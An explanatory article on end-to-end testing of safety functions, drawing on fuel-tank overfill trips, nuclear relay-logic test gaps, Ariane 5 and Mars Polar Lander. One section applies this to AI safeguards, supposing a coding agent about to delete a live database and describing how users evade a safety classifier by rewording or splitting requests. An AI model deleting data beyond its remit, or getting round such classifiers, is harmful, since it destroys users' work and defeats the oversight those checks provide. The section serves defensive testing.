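# End-to-end verification of safety functions, from industrial interlocks to AI safeguards

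## What is a safety function, and what does testing it end to end mean?

A safety function is a complete chain that senses a dangerous condition, decides how to respond, and acts to prevent or limit harm. The chain may include instruments, software, machinery and people. Engineers can test each part separately and find nothing wrong, yet the chain can still fail to act when the danger arrives, because of a faulty connection between two parts or an assumption that nobody checked. They look for such faults with an end-to-end test, presenting the dangerous condition at the chain's input and checking for the protective action at its output. Chemical plants, fuel depots and nuclear power stations depend on safety functions, as do AI products in which one piece of software looks for harmful content and another has to stop it.

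IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for electrical and electronic safety functions. Its introductory guide (IEC, 2004) includes in the chain every part needed to carry out the function, from the sensor through the control logic and communication links to the final actuator, along with any critical action by a human operator. The guide's example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Opening the cover has to stop the blade, which makes this an interlock, a safety function that blocks or stops an operation unless stated conditions hold. When the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. Testing the cover switch alone cannot confirm this, because the stopping time depends on the motor and the brake, and a worn brake can take longer than one second to stop the blade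 even when the switch works.

### A tank that must not overflow

A fuel tank shows the same chain on a larger scale. In *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), the Process Safety Leadership Group, a British body of industry, unions and regulators, uses the example of a tank 20 m high that holds 10,000 m³ and fills at up to 1,200 m³ an hour. At that rate the level rises 4 cm a minute. The group treats the top of the wall as the point where fuel escapes.

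The group's design for a new tank has a level sensor near the top, a logic unit (engineers say "logic solver") and a valve on the inlet pipe. The valve is the final element, the part that carries out the protective action. When fuel reaches 19.92 m, the sensor's signal changes. The logic unit compares that signal with the condition in its program and commands the valve to shut. The valve also closes when it loses power, so a power cut stops the flow too. The group allows two minutes from the sensor's signal to the end of all flow into the tank. In that time 40 m³ of fuel enters and raises the level by 8 cm, which is how the group arrives at 19.92 m. The two minutes must also allow for someone in the control room to close a second valve if the first does not respond. The group calls the 8 cm a bare minimum because surges during filling, or warming of the fuel afterwards, could use up some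 of it.

An alarm 20 cm lower, at 19.72 m, gives the operators five minutes to stop the transfer by hand. If they succeed, the automatic trip is not needed.

The trip has its own sensor, separate from the gauge operators use to run the tank day to day. Chad McGuire, Jessica Lo and Erik Mathiason of the instrument maker Emerson, writing in the chemical engineers' magazine CEP (2015), state the general rule that the control system and the safety system should share no components, though they concede that real plants do not always follow it. If one gauge did both jobs on the tank and stuck at 15 m, it would cause the overfilling and disable the protection against it.

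### Why nobody notices that it has failed

Each time someone fills the tank, they informally check the daily gauge but not the trip. As long as the operators and their alarm prevent an overfill, fuel never reaches the upper sensor and the logic unit never signals the valve to close. If a technician has left a wire off its terminal, or the valve has seized open, the control room looks the same as it did when everything worked.

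Some failures are easy to detect. A typical level transmitter reports its reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, and electronics can easily recognise a current outside that range as a fault. A transmitter stuck at a believable value within the range is harder to detect. McGuire, Lo and Mathiason class this fault as a dangerous undetected failure if the transmitter's internal diagnostics miss it, because it disables the function and gives no sign until somebody tests the function or needs it. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that the chance that such a failure has already happened grows with time until someone finds and repairs it. Engineers average that chance over the interval between tests to get the function's probability of failure on demand.

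Self-checking electronics help with some parts of a safety function more than others. Prasad Goteti, a safety engineer at Honeywell, reports in *How and When Do I Validate, Proof Test and Re-Validate My SIS* that most logic units of the grade that plants buy for demanding duties detect at least 99% of their own dangerous failures, usually within seconds. That figure covers only the logic unit, not whether a valve that has stood open for six years will move.

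Plants therefore carry out proof tests, which are periodic tests for failures that normal operation hides. A proof test can itself introduce a fault. Staff at the Buncefield oil depot in England periodically tested a tank's high-level switch and left it effectively inoperable afterwards, according to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011).

### Component, integration and end-to-end tests

A component test examines one part while the parts connected to it are absent, simulated or assumed to work. For the tank, a technician dips the sensor in liquid on a workbench and sees the signal change. A colleague feeds an artificial signal into the logic unit and reads the correct command at its output. Someone else closes and reopens the valve from a local panel. All three tests pass, but none of them shows that the sensor's cable runs to the right input, or that the command goes to this tank's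 valve rather than a neighbouring tank's.

An integration test joins two or more parts and checks that they work together. The technician might inject a "tank full" current at the transmitter's terminals and watch the inlet valve shut, which tests the wiring, the program and the valve. A sensor coated in residue or mounted 30 cm too high would still pass. Goteti accepts separate tests of the parts before installation, but for the installed function he wants the high level simulated at the sensing device where possible, not electronically from the transmitter.

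In an end-to-end test, liquid reaches the sensor and the tester confirms that flow into the tank stops within two minutes. The Process Safety Leadership Group asks for such a test as far as is reasonably practicable, including both the detector at the liquid surface and the final element, and prefers that real liquid operate the sensor. Filling the tank to 19.92 m would be the most realistic test, but it is risky because if the sensor has failed, the crew has two minutes before the tank overflows. For other functions, HSE mentions different obstacles to full testing, including parts that a test would destroy, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, and parts that staff cannot test in the usual way while the plant is running.

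When one complete test is impractical, the group accepts several partial tests, provided they overlap so that every part of the function is tested. Suppose one test runs from the wet sensor to the terminals of the logic unit, and another starts by forcing a value inside the program and ends at the valve. Neither test covers the electronic card that converts the current at the terminals into a value in the program. Starting the second test at or before the terminals closes the gap. Nuclear plants have passed their tests while similar gaps left parts of the safety logic untested.

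A label such as "sensor test" may not show how much the test leaves out. A level device for overfill protection contains a sensing element, measurement electronics and output circuitry. Chemical Engineering's *Proof testing level measurement devices in storage tank safety systems* describes partial proof tests that verify only one or two of these parts.

End-to-end tests can also miss faults. If the tank has two upper sensors, either of which can close the valve, a tester who wets both will see the valve shut even if one sensor failed a year ago. HSE lists redundant channels among the places where a test method can fall short. When an end-to-end test fails, the engineer knows that the valve did not close but not which part failed, so component tests remain necessary.

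### Verification and validation

Every test so far checks the tank against a written requirement that flow must stop within two minutes of the level reaching 19.92 m. Checking a system against its specification is called verification. In systems engineering, validation usually means checking whether the specification is right for the hazard.

The Process Safety Leadership Group's second worked example describes a tank with the same height, capacity and filling rate as the tank in the first, but with an internal roof that floats on the fuel. That roof strikes a stiffening beam at 19.5 m, so the trip has to act at 19.42 m. Suppose an engineer copies the figure of 19.92 m from the first tank's documents to the second's. The sensor responds at 19.92 m and the valve closes on time, so the system passes every test against that specification, short of filling the tank. In a real overfill, the roof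 would hit the beam 42 cm below the trip point.

Investigators have often traced failures to errors of this type. A slide set from IEC (2022) summarises a Health and Safety Executive study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The study attributed 44% of the incidents primarily to the specification, more than twice the share of any other phase. The sample is small and includes only failures, so the percentage is rough. It is still a reason for caution about end-to-end tests that take their pass criteria from the specification, because they repeat any mistakes in it.

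Goteti notes that IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries, uses "validation" to mean demonstrating that the installed function meets its safety requirements specification. This is verification in the usage above. A plant record that describes the trip as validated therefore does not show that anyone checked whether 19.92 m was the right height.

### The same chain in an AI product

Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that can run commands on a company's computers, is about to delete a live customer database. A safety classifier (a model or rule that labels inputs, outputs or actions as allowed or not) gives the command a score of 0.93 for destructive action. The product's policy is to stop any command that scores above 0.8 in this category and alert an engineer. The software that executes commands then has to refuse this one, a step called enforcement, which has the same role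 as the valve.

| Tank | AI product |
|---|---|
| Fuel level | The user's text, the model's reply, or the action an agent is about to take |
| Level sensor | Safety classifier |
| Logic unit and its trip point | Threshold on the score, and the policy that fixes the response |
| Inlet valve | Enforcement: a block, a stop or a redaction |
| Alarm in the control room | Alert to a review queue or to an engineer on call |
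| Operator | The person who reads the alert and responds |

The same kinds of test apply here. Running the classifier on 10,000 labelled commands and counting its mistakes is a component test, however large the collection. Sending a high score into the policy software and checking that it issues a stop is an integration test. In an end-to-end test, the agent attempts the deletion on a disposable copy of the database, through the same route real commands take, and the tester then checks whether the copy is still there.

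Many AI safeguards end with a person responding, and the Process Safety Leadership Group is somewhat wary of relying on human response. An operator who answers an alarm has to observe it, diagnose the problem, plan a response and act while there is still time to prevent the accident. The group advises analysts to assume that an ordinary alarm function fails on at least one demand in ten, and on more if the operators are short of time. Claiming a lower failure rate requires a formal assessment that includes the human response. If an element of the alarm chain is missing, or shared with another layer of protection, the group's simplest recommendation is to claim no risk reduction. The coding agent may need only a second to delete a database, so an alert that an engineer reads four minutes later can help with recovery but cannot prevent the deletion.

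For common kinds of misuse, a broken safeguard can be easier to notice in the AI product than in the tank. A classifier in a busy service flags inputs every day, so if the blocking step fails, the number of blocked requests may drop suddenly. A safeguard against a rare and grave request can be triggered as rarely as the trip at 19.92 m, so this count may not reveal its failure.

The comparison is weaker for errors. A level sensor that misses a full tank is broken and can be repaired, but a classifier that misses a harmful request may be working as its developers built it. At almost any threshold, some harmful inputs score too low and some harmless ones too high, and lowering the threshold reduces misses but blocks more legitimate work. One blocked request therefore shows that the chain is connected, at least for that request, but gives little information about how many other harmful requests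 get through. Even if a tester sends 100 harmful requests, chosen at random from the kind the product will receive, and all 100 are blocked, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). Testers need separate tests for whether the classifier's finding leads to a block and how often the classifier makes the right finding.

Evasion is the more serious difference. People will reword a request, or spread it over several innocent-looking messages, until the score drops below the threshold, whereas fuel does not adapt to get past a sensor. McGuire, Lo and Mathiason describe failure on demand as a coincidence in which the plant needs a shutdown while the sensor happens to be in a failed state. The odds are small because the two events are ordinarily unrelated. An attacker removes the coincidence by searching for an input that the classifier misses and sending it. The IEC guide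 of 2004 states that IEC 61508 does not cover precautions against unauthorised persons who damage or otherwise adversely affect functional safety. Anyone who applies the standard's methods to an AI safeguard therefore needs another way to account for attackers.

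## How did nuclear plants pass their tests while parts of the safety logic went untested?

In January 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent Generic Letter 96-01, *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits*, to every holder of a reactor licence or construction permit. The letter concerned incomplete tests of safety logic, the circuits that shut a reactor down or start its emergency equipment. Several plants had passed their tests, some for years, without exercising all the wires and contacts in those circuits. The NRC had already sent plants six notices since October 1988, but similar gaps kept turning up.

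### A test in several steps

These circuits relied heavily on relays, which are switches worked by an electromagnet. When current flows through a relay's coil, the relay opens or closes contacts in other circuits. For instance, a relay that responds to low water in the reactor might close a contact in the circuit that starts a pump. The coil can work while a contact is dirty, welded shut or wired to the wrong place, so seeing the relay move does not show that its contacts work.

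Plants usually test safety functions in pieces, often for good reason. In *Post-installation and Post-maintenance Testing*, written for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2014) gives the example of a backup system that stops a boiling water reactor by pumping in a boron solution. To keep the solution out of the reactor, workers run the pump in a closed loop with a small test tank. They test the control circuit and the explosive valves separately. Lochbaum warns that successful tests from A to B, B to C and C to D do not always ensure that A leads to D.

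The rules for these tests come from a reactor's technical specifications, the part of its licence that lists what must work and how staff must check it. At the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, the specifications called the full check of a safety circuit a logic system functional test. The test had to cover "all relays and contacts" in the circuit and show that every component was "operable per design intent". Where practicable, it had to carry the safety action through to completion, with pumps starting and valves moving.

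Plants may perform such a test in sequential or overlapping steps, but together the steps must cover everything in the definition. The steps must overlap, as in the fuel tank's partial tests. Every contact must also perform its own function in at least one step, with a result the tester can see. Records that each step passed do not show that either condition was met.

Test procedures at the Duane Arnold nuclear plant left some relay contacts untested, the NRC reported in *Inadequate Testing of Relay Contacts in Safety-Related Logic Systems* (1988). In the first phase of the test, the procedure told technicians to isolate or block these contacts while they checked that the relay operated. In the second, it told them to bypass the same contacts, for example with temporary wires called jumpers, while they tested the rest of the circuit. A failure of the contacts could have disabled either of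 two systems that pump cooling water into the reactor. According to the NRC, the operator had apparently interpreted "all relays and contacts" as excluding relay contacts.

### Warnings before 1996

The problem was older than the 1988 notice. In November 1979 the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse told the NRC about an undetectable failure in the system that starts emergency equipment, and by January 1980 it had recommended updated test procedures. A month later, Westinghouse's *Undetectable Failure in Engineered Safety Features Actuation System* (1980) reported that the owner of an affected plant had found that these tests would be inconclusive under a specific set of conditions.

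At the LaSalle plant in Illinois, the gap came from how staff simulated a power failure. A reactor's safety pumps draw power from an emergency bus, a set of conductors that the outside grid normally feeds. If the grid fails, undervoltage relays should open the breaker between the grid and the bus, and a diesel generator should then start and connect. LaSalle's staff opened that breaker by hand. The rest of the sequence worked correctly, but the test didn't check the two relay contacts that should have opened the breaker. If the breaker had stayed closed in a real power failure, the diesel would not have connected automatically.

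An NRC inspection team noticed this gap at the LaSalle plant in November 1991. The NRC's *Inadequate Testing of Emergency Bus Undervoltage Logic Circuitry* (1992) reports that it affected all six electrical divisions of the plant's two reactors. For the new test, staff opened switches that cut off the voltage signal to the relays, then checked that the breakers tripped. The circuits passed, as did those at Byron and Braidwood, where LaSalle's owner, Commonwealth Edison, had found similar gaps in testing.

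A 1993 NRC notice describes a diesel generator that passed its monthly tests throughout an operating cycle, the period between refuelling shutdowns. In those tests, operators closed the generator's output breaker by hand, which bypassed the circuit that closes it automatically. Only an integrated test, done once per cycle, revealed a fault. That test simulates a loss of outside power together with a loss of reactor coolant. The NRC pointed out that the generator could have been inoperable for the entire cycle.

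Other notices covered diesel generators (1991), the contacts in manual shutdown switches (February 1993) and the systems that start emergency equipment (May 1993). In March 1995 the NRC reported new cases at Cooper, Waterford 3, Grand Gulf, both units of Arkansas Nuclear One, and Fermi 2.

### Fermi 2

Detroit Edison's *Licensee Event Report (LER) No. 94-003-02* (1994) details gaps in testing at Fermi 2, the boiling water reactor it ran in Michigan. The plant had four diesel generators. When voltage on an emergency bus drops, relays disconnect selected equipment from the bus (load shedding) and start a diesel generator. Once the generator's breaker closes, a load sequencer reconnects the equipment in stages, because starting it all at once could overload the generator.

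On 15 July 1994, with no fuel in the reactor, an engineer was revising a test procedure to account for newly installed switches. The instrumentation staff had also asked for a check that their tests overlapped with the electrical ones. The engineer found a gap in the testing of the start circuit for the pumps that remove residual heat from the reactor. One procedure tested the circuit's electrical parts and another tested its instrumentation parts, but neither tested the conductors joining the two. Both tests would have passed even if one of those conductors had been broken. The procedures also did not check that a breaker would stay open while the undervoltage signal was present.

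Detroit Edison declared all four diesels inoperable. Under the technical specifications, a diesel was inoperable whenever its load-shedding logic was inoperable, and the company could not count the logic as operable until it had been fully tested. The company described the diesels as otherwise functional.

The company then checked more procedures and found more gaps. The tests for the other three emergency buses also overlapped too little and missed, among other things, a second automatic circuit for closing the diesel breakers. By November the review had reached the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down.

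| What staff had checked at Fermi 2 | What they had not checked |
|---|---|
| The electrical and instrumentation parts of a pump's start circuit | The conductors between them |
| That the emergency cooling logic started the diesels | Each of several start paths on its own |
| That emergency cooling water for equipment came on | Whether the load sequencer or a separate low-pressure signal had started it |
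| The contact that orders four service water pumps to stop | Whether the four pump breakers opened |
| Emergency lighting and an equipment cooler in one electrical division | The same equipment in the other division |

Detroit Edison missed several chances to find these gaps. Its staff wrote the load-shedding procedures in early 1988, after discovering that nobody was testing the function of that logic at all. The company said the writers knew a test was necessary but did not fully understand how much overlap it needed, and that the circuits were complex. In 1991 the instrumentation staff asked the electrical maintenance staff to check the overlap between their procedures, and the reviewer missed the problem for much the same reason. Responsibility for the procedures moved to another group in January 1993. The company credited the discovery partly to electrical and instrumentation engineers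 working side by side. It never determined why the tests covered the lighting and the cooler in one division but not in the other.

### Two contacts and one pump

Most of the gaps in the table are easy to see once an engineer looks for them. The gaps in the diesel start paths are harder to see because the diesels started in every test. A smaller circuit with two contacts in parallel shows what such a test can miss.

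Suppose contact A closes when water in the reactor is low and contact B closes when pressure in the surrounding containment is high. Either contact alone should start a pump. The four possible combinations of signals are below, first for a sound circuit and then for two faulty ones.

| Low-water signal to A | High-pressure signal to B | Both contacts sound | A never closes | A stuck closed, B never closes |
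|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Pump off | Pump off | Pump runs (wrong) |
| No | Yes | Pump runs | Pump runs | Pump runs |
| Yes | No | Pump runs | Pump off (wrong) | Pump runs |
| Yes | Yes | Pump runs | Pump runs | Pump runs |

A pump may be wired to start when either contact A closes on low water or contact B closes on high containment pressure. If A is broken but a tester sends both signals at once, the pump still starts through B and the test passes. If a leak later lowers the water without raising the pressure enough to close B, the pump will stay off.

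Sending each signal separately exposes the broken A. It does not expose the fault in the last column, where the stuck contact keeps the pump running regardless of the signals and hides the dead B. To find that fault, the tester has to send no signal and check that the pump stays off. These three checks catch every combination of contacts that never close or never open, and sending both signals together would catch no more of them. With *n* contacts in parallel, the tester needs *n* + 1 checks instead of the 2ⁿ combinations in the full table. A single test that signals ten contacts at once would pass even if nine of them never closed.

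Readers can easily confuse the two kinds of gap, as the NRC's own wording shows. In its draft letter, *Proposed Generic Communication Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits* (1995), the NRC wrote that Fermi 2's start paths "were not being tested". The final letter added the word "separately". Detroit Edison wrote two new procedures to test the diesel start logic, and the logic passed.

Fermi 2 also had tests that could miss a stuck contact. After the 1994 findings, the company drew diagrams showing where its electrical tests overlapped. In September 1995, with the reactor at 96% power, reviewers using these diagrams found that some tests did not confirm that contacts parallel to the one under test were open. A parallel contact stuck closed could therefore produce what Detroit Edison's *Technical Specification Violation Due to Inadequate Surveillance Testing* (1995) calls a "false satisfactory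 test". The company again declared all four diesels inoperable.

The company argued that the practical danger was small. In the load sequencer, a stuck parallel contact would still connect the equipment, but too early. If every doubtful contact had failed, the worst-affected diesel would have picked up about 185 horsepower of extra load at once. In an earlier test, the company had started a diesel with roughly 800 horsepower more than the normal initial load of 2,000. The NRC let the company postpone the missing tests until the next outage. The company's argument holds only while the stuck contact stays in place. If a technician later replaced it without testing the contact beside it, the repair could remove the only working connection to the equipment.

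### What the NRC asked plants to do

In the generic letter, the NRC asked each plant to compare its electrical schematics and logic diagrams with its test procedures for the reactor protection system, the logic that starts emergency equipment, and load shedding and sequencing for the diesels. A reviewer can do this by marking on the drawings every contact and wire that the procedures exercise, then looking at what remains unmarked. Starting from the drawings matters because a reviewer who reads only a procedure can miss whatever its writer forgot to include.

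The NRC specifically mentioned parallel logic, interlocks, bypasses and inhibit circuits. A bypass lets staff disable a trip when conditions allow, and an inhibit blocks an action. A test that starts pumps and opens valves can miss faults in both, because those faults appear only when something should be prevented. At Fermi 2, for example, Detroit Edison had not fully tested the contacts that stop a bypass from disabling certain reactor trips in the wrong operating mode.

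Plants then had to correct their procedures or, where they could justify relief from a test, ask the NRC to amend the technical specifications. They had until they restarted after the first refuelling shutdown that began at least a year after the letter. The draft letter had allowed only 90 days.

The final letter also included a reminder, absent from the draft, to run a full functional test after any modification to the logic and not to rely on routine tests. A routine test is written for the circuit as its author knew it, so it may miss a wire added later. At the Palisades plant in Michigan, a 1992 modification added a connection that disabled the reactor trip for high containment pressure. After the NRC issued a notice of violation in September 1995, the plant's owner, Consumers Power, committed to re-evaluating its responses to earlier notices on inadequate circuit modifications and testing,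 including the one from 1988.

The earlier notices had required no action and no reply. In its 1996 letter, the NRC asked plants to review their procedures and required them to answer in writing under oath. The review itself was not strictly required, although Lochbaum writes that it was. A plant that declined the review had to propose an alternative and justify its safety. The NRC estimated that each response would take an average of 2,000 hours of work.

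The NRC's advisers were divided on whether the letter was the right tool. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Final Generic Letter, "Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits"* (1995) records the committee's view that existing inspection programmes were a more appropriate way to handle the issue. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, had also offered to help develop a more effective approach. Two committee members, Thomas Kress and William Shack, disagreed and wanted the letter issued. The committee had a point, since NRC inspectors had found the gaps at Duane Arnold and LaSalle. But they had found them plant by plant, and at Fermi 2 the operator found most of the problems through its own line-by-line comparison. The NRC issued the letter four weeks after the committee gave its advice.

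### What plants found afterwards

Fermi 2's event reports show the most about what such a comparison can uncover, although the company began its review before Generic Letter 96-01. Other plants reported gaps after their own reviews. The NRC's *Forwards LER 96-003-00 re inadequate testing of safety related logic* (1996) is a catalogue entry for an event report that one plant filed in connection with the letter. The entry's title shows that testing was inadequate, but not whether the untested logic worked.

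Contacts continued to cause problems. The NRC's *Reactor Trip Breakers and Surveillance Testing of Auxiliary Contacts* (1997) discusses contacts that change position when a reactor's trip breaker opens and signal this to other safety circuits. One plant should have revised its procedure to check these contacts after reassembly. The NRC suggested that other plants check whether their tests verified such contacts with the breaker both open and closed. The pump example needs a check with no signal for the same reason.

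Fermi 2 itself had a different testing error that outlasted all of these reviews. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Futility at the Utility* (2007), workers tested the protection system for the plant's diesel generators against the "wrong answer key" from August 1986 to August 2006. The error was therefore eight years old when the company began checking its overlaps. Comparing drawings with procedures can show that a test reaches every contact but still miss a wrong pass criterion. The group is a critic of the NRC, but it claims only that the system "may never have been adequate".

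### How dangerous the gaps were

The NRC thought that plants had probably omitted "only very small portions" of the circuits from their tests, and it knew of no case in which an identified gap had left a safety system unavailable when it was needed. In most cases the affected logic worked when plants tested it properly. At Fermi 2, Detroit Edison reported no failed components, and the retests it had completed by the end of November 1994 were successful. Since nobody had needed to repair those circuits, they had very probably been sound all along.

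A small omission can still matter. If the only conductor between a relay and a pump is broken, the pump will not start, even if tests have covered the other 99% of the circuit. The NRC was most concerned about the reactor protection system, because risk studies showed that its unavailability was one of the main contributors to the risk of core damage. The agency ranked the automatic start of emergency cooling lower because operators could start that equipment by hand, though the extra work would make a mistake more likely.

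The lack of a known failure during an event is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Plants seldom need these functions, so a disabled one can go years before an event requires it. The disabled trip at Palisades and the diesel whose monthly tests missed a fault are both consistent with the NRC's statement, because each fault was found before an accident occurred.

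## Why can every component pass and the whole function still fail?

Overlapping tests can close gaps like the untested conductors at Fermi 2. But a function can still fail when tests have covered every connection and every part has passed, because the rest of the system can expose a part to conditions other than the ones its testers chose. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described this problem in general terms in the 1980s. Inquiries into lost spacecraft and two airliner crashes show how it arises in practice.

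### Two axioms about testing

Weyuker's *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (1986) proposes eight axioms that any adequacy criterion, a rule for deciding when to stop testing a program, should satisfy. One common criterion requires tests to run every statement at least once. Branch coverage is stricter and requires both outcomes of every decision, while path coverage requires every route through the program. A program that meets a criterion has been tested to a minimum standard but may still be incorrect. Two of the axioms concern the relation between a program and its parts.

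Suppose a program runs P and passes the results to Q. Under the axiom of anticomposition, for some programs P and Q, a set of test inputs can adequately test P, and the results P produces from them can adequately test Q, but the same inputs do not adequately test the combined program.

For example, the fuel tank from earlier might have two programs. Program P calculates how fast the level is rising, in centimetres a minute. Program Q uses that rate to show the operator how long the level will take to rise another 20 cm.

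```
P:  if the inlet valve is shut then rate = 0
    else rate = 4

Q:  if the operator asks for the time left then minutes = 20 / rate
    else minutes = blank
```

| Inlet valve | Operator asks? | Result | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | No | Blank | Yes |
| Open | Yes | 5 minutes | Yes |
| Open | No | Blank | No |
| Shut | Yes | Division by zero | No |

The two tests cover both paths through P, and the values they produce cover both paths through Q, so by the path criterion the tests are adequate for each program. But the combined program has four paths, and it crashes on one of the two that the tests miss.

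Statement and branch coverage would not reveal this gap. The same two tests run every statement of the combined program and take both outcomes of every decision, so both measures would be 100%. Weyuker notes that neither criterion satisfies anticomposition, although both were widely used. Her own example for the path criterion is less alarming than the tank example, because no input could take the path that her tests miss.

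The axiom of antidecomposition covers the reverse case. It holds that there is some program P, with a component Q inside it, for which T adequately tests P but the values that reach Q during those tests do not adequately test Q. Weyuker's illustration is a sorting routine inside a program that only ever passes it data already in order. A very small version would be:

```
P:  read n
    list = 1, 2, 3, ..., n
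    sort list into ascending order      (this step is Q)
    print the last item
```

Suppose the sorting routine is broken and returns every list unchanged. P still prints the right answer for every whole number from 1 upwards, so even testing all of them would not expose the fault. A programmer who later copies the routine into a program with unsorted lists will get wrong answers, even though the routine never caused one in P.

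Weyuker claims only that such programs exist, so tests or proofs of the parts can still provide evidence about the whole under suitable conditions.

### Ariane 5 and the simulated guidance units

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up on 4 June 1996, about 30 seconds after lift-off. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket had two inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, which measured its attitude and motion. The main computer used their data to steer the engine nozzles.

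Both units ran the same software, almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included a routine that aligned the unit before launch and then kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4 this let the launch team restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 had no use for it in flight, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded the limit. The standby unit shut down, and the active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened.

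The supplier had tested the unit under environmental conditions harsher than those expected for Ariane 5. The project had also run many simulated flights in a closed loop, where steering commands change the simulated rocket's motion and therefore the next sensor readings. These simulations used much of the real equipment, but software modules replaced both inertial units. The modules imitated the units' output without simulating their internal workings in detail, so they could not reproduce the overflow. In other tests, engineers connected a real unit to the main computer, but only to check the electrical connection and basic communication.

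The project had originally planned to include the real units in the simulated flights, with artificial signals in place of their gyroscopes and accelerometers. It dropped the plan in 1992 for four reasons:

- The units should already count as fully qualified by their own tests.
- The electronics producing the artificial signals could not match the precision that the navigation software needed.
- Engineers could simulate a unit's failures only with a model, not with real equipment.
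- The unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which would complicate the connection and might reduce precision further.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the project should have given up some accuracy to test the real equipment in the system. It saw "a definite risk" in treating the unit as validated by qualification on its own or by its earlier use on Ariane 4. Those two assumptions correspond closely to Weyuker's two axioms. The unit's own tests did not show how it would behave in the new rocket, and the conversion had never received a number too large for it during Ariane 4's flights.

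The missing test would have given a real unit the signals of an Ariane 5 countdown and flight. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software on a computer with the flight's trajectory data, and it failed in the same way, which is strong evidence that the test would have exposed the fault. The supplier could have found the fault by feeding those signals to the unit alone, but it was not required to, because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

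### The leg test that nobody repeated

Mars Polar Lander had a function much like an interlock. Each of its three legs had a sensor to detect the ground, and the software then had to stop the descent engines within 50 milliseconds so that they would not tip the lander over. The lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, but controllers never heard from it after its descent. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission, and a review board concluded in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the engines had probably shut down too early. The board could not rule out other causes because the lander sent no data on the way down.

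The software read each leg sensor every 10 milliseconds, and two touchdown readings in a row set a flag for that leg. It started reading the sensors long before landing to keep the processor's workload steady, but was not supposed to use the readings until radar showed a height of 40 m. At that point it would mark any sensor still signalling touchdown as faulty, ignore it, and enable the shutdown.

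The legs unfolded earlier, at about 1,500 m, and the jolt could make a sensor falsely indicate touchdown for a few milliseconds. The flag remained set after the false signal ended. At 40 m the sensor read normally and passed its health check, but the software used the old flag, which indicated that the lander was on the ground. It would then have stopped the engines, and the lander would have hit the surface at about 22 metres a second.

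According to JPL, engineers had several chances to catch this. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals, but nobody recognised their importance. Two weeks later, reviewers went through the touchdown code without considering the false signals, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not present. The software team tested a sensor stuck on, and the software correctly ignored it. This gave the engineers some confidence, but they did not test a signal that came and went.

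On 4 June 1998, technicians deployed the legs with the touchdown software running. The sensors were wired incorrectly because of an error in a wiring drawing, so the software received no useful signal from them. When the technicians pushed up on the footpads to simulate a landing, the software did not detect touchdown. They corrected the wiring and repeated the footpad test, and the software detected touchdown, but they did not repeat the leg deployment.

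The second push only partly tested the repair. It confirmed the path from the sensor to the software but left out the jolt that would have sent a false signal along it. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) recommends, as a general lesson, that teams rerun a test after correcting a deficiency in it unless they have a clear rationale not to.

Repeating the deployment would probably have set the flag. A false signal lasting 20 milliseconds or more always produced two readings in a row, and one lasting 10 to 20 milliseconds could, depending on its timing. Engineers later deployed the legs of a similar lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber. In the first test, one leg produced a false signal that would have triggered an early shutdown. In the second, two legs did.

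JPL concluded only that repeating the test "might have detected" the fault. The flag has no effect on the engines until the software reaches its 40 m step, so a test that stopped once the legs were down could have passed again. Engineers discovered the problem by accident while testing the lander being prepared for 2001. Someone pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, released it on realising the mistake, and was surprised when the engine shutdown came early.

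### A fault at the boundary between mission phases

Teams often test a long mission one phase at a time, which can hide faults that depend on what happened in the previous phase. Mars Polar Lander had a second software fault of this kind. The lander carried a backup for its radio receiver and associated parts. If it received no command from Earth for a set period, the software was supposed to assume the active equipment had failed and switch to the backup.

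The logic worked during the flight to Mars. After landing, however, an extra condition made the software skip the rest of the routine until a new command had arrived. If the receiver had failed during the descent, no command could arrive, so the software would never switch to the backup. A second error had the same effect. The software restarted the 24-hour waiting period every time the lander woke from sleep, and the lander was never awake for a full 24 hours.

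The individual software tests apparently covered only the logic for the cruise to Mars. Several integration tests ran from descent into the landed phase, so they looked like end-to-end tests, but after each simulated landing the testers sent commands to set up the fault they wanted to study. According to JPL, this was the wrong way to test for a receiver that had failed during descent. A receiver that had already failed could not have received those commands.

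The missing test would have disabled the receiver before landing, sent nothing afterwards and used the settings planned for the surface. Either error alone would have prevented the switch. This follows directly from the code, so it does not depend on a sensor's timing or a person's reaction.

The fault's practical consequences are less clear. A separate sequence would normally have switched most of the equipment to the backup a few days after landing, and JPL thought it unlikely that the receiver had failed during the descent. The review found the fault only after the loss, by working backwards from possible failures to the code that should have handled them.

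### The alerts missing from Boeing's simulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed soon after take-off, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 189 and 157 people. Both had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor measured a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights the left sensor gave false high readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

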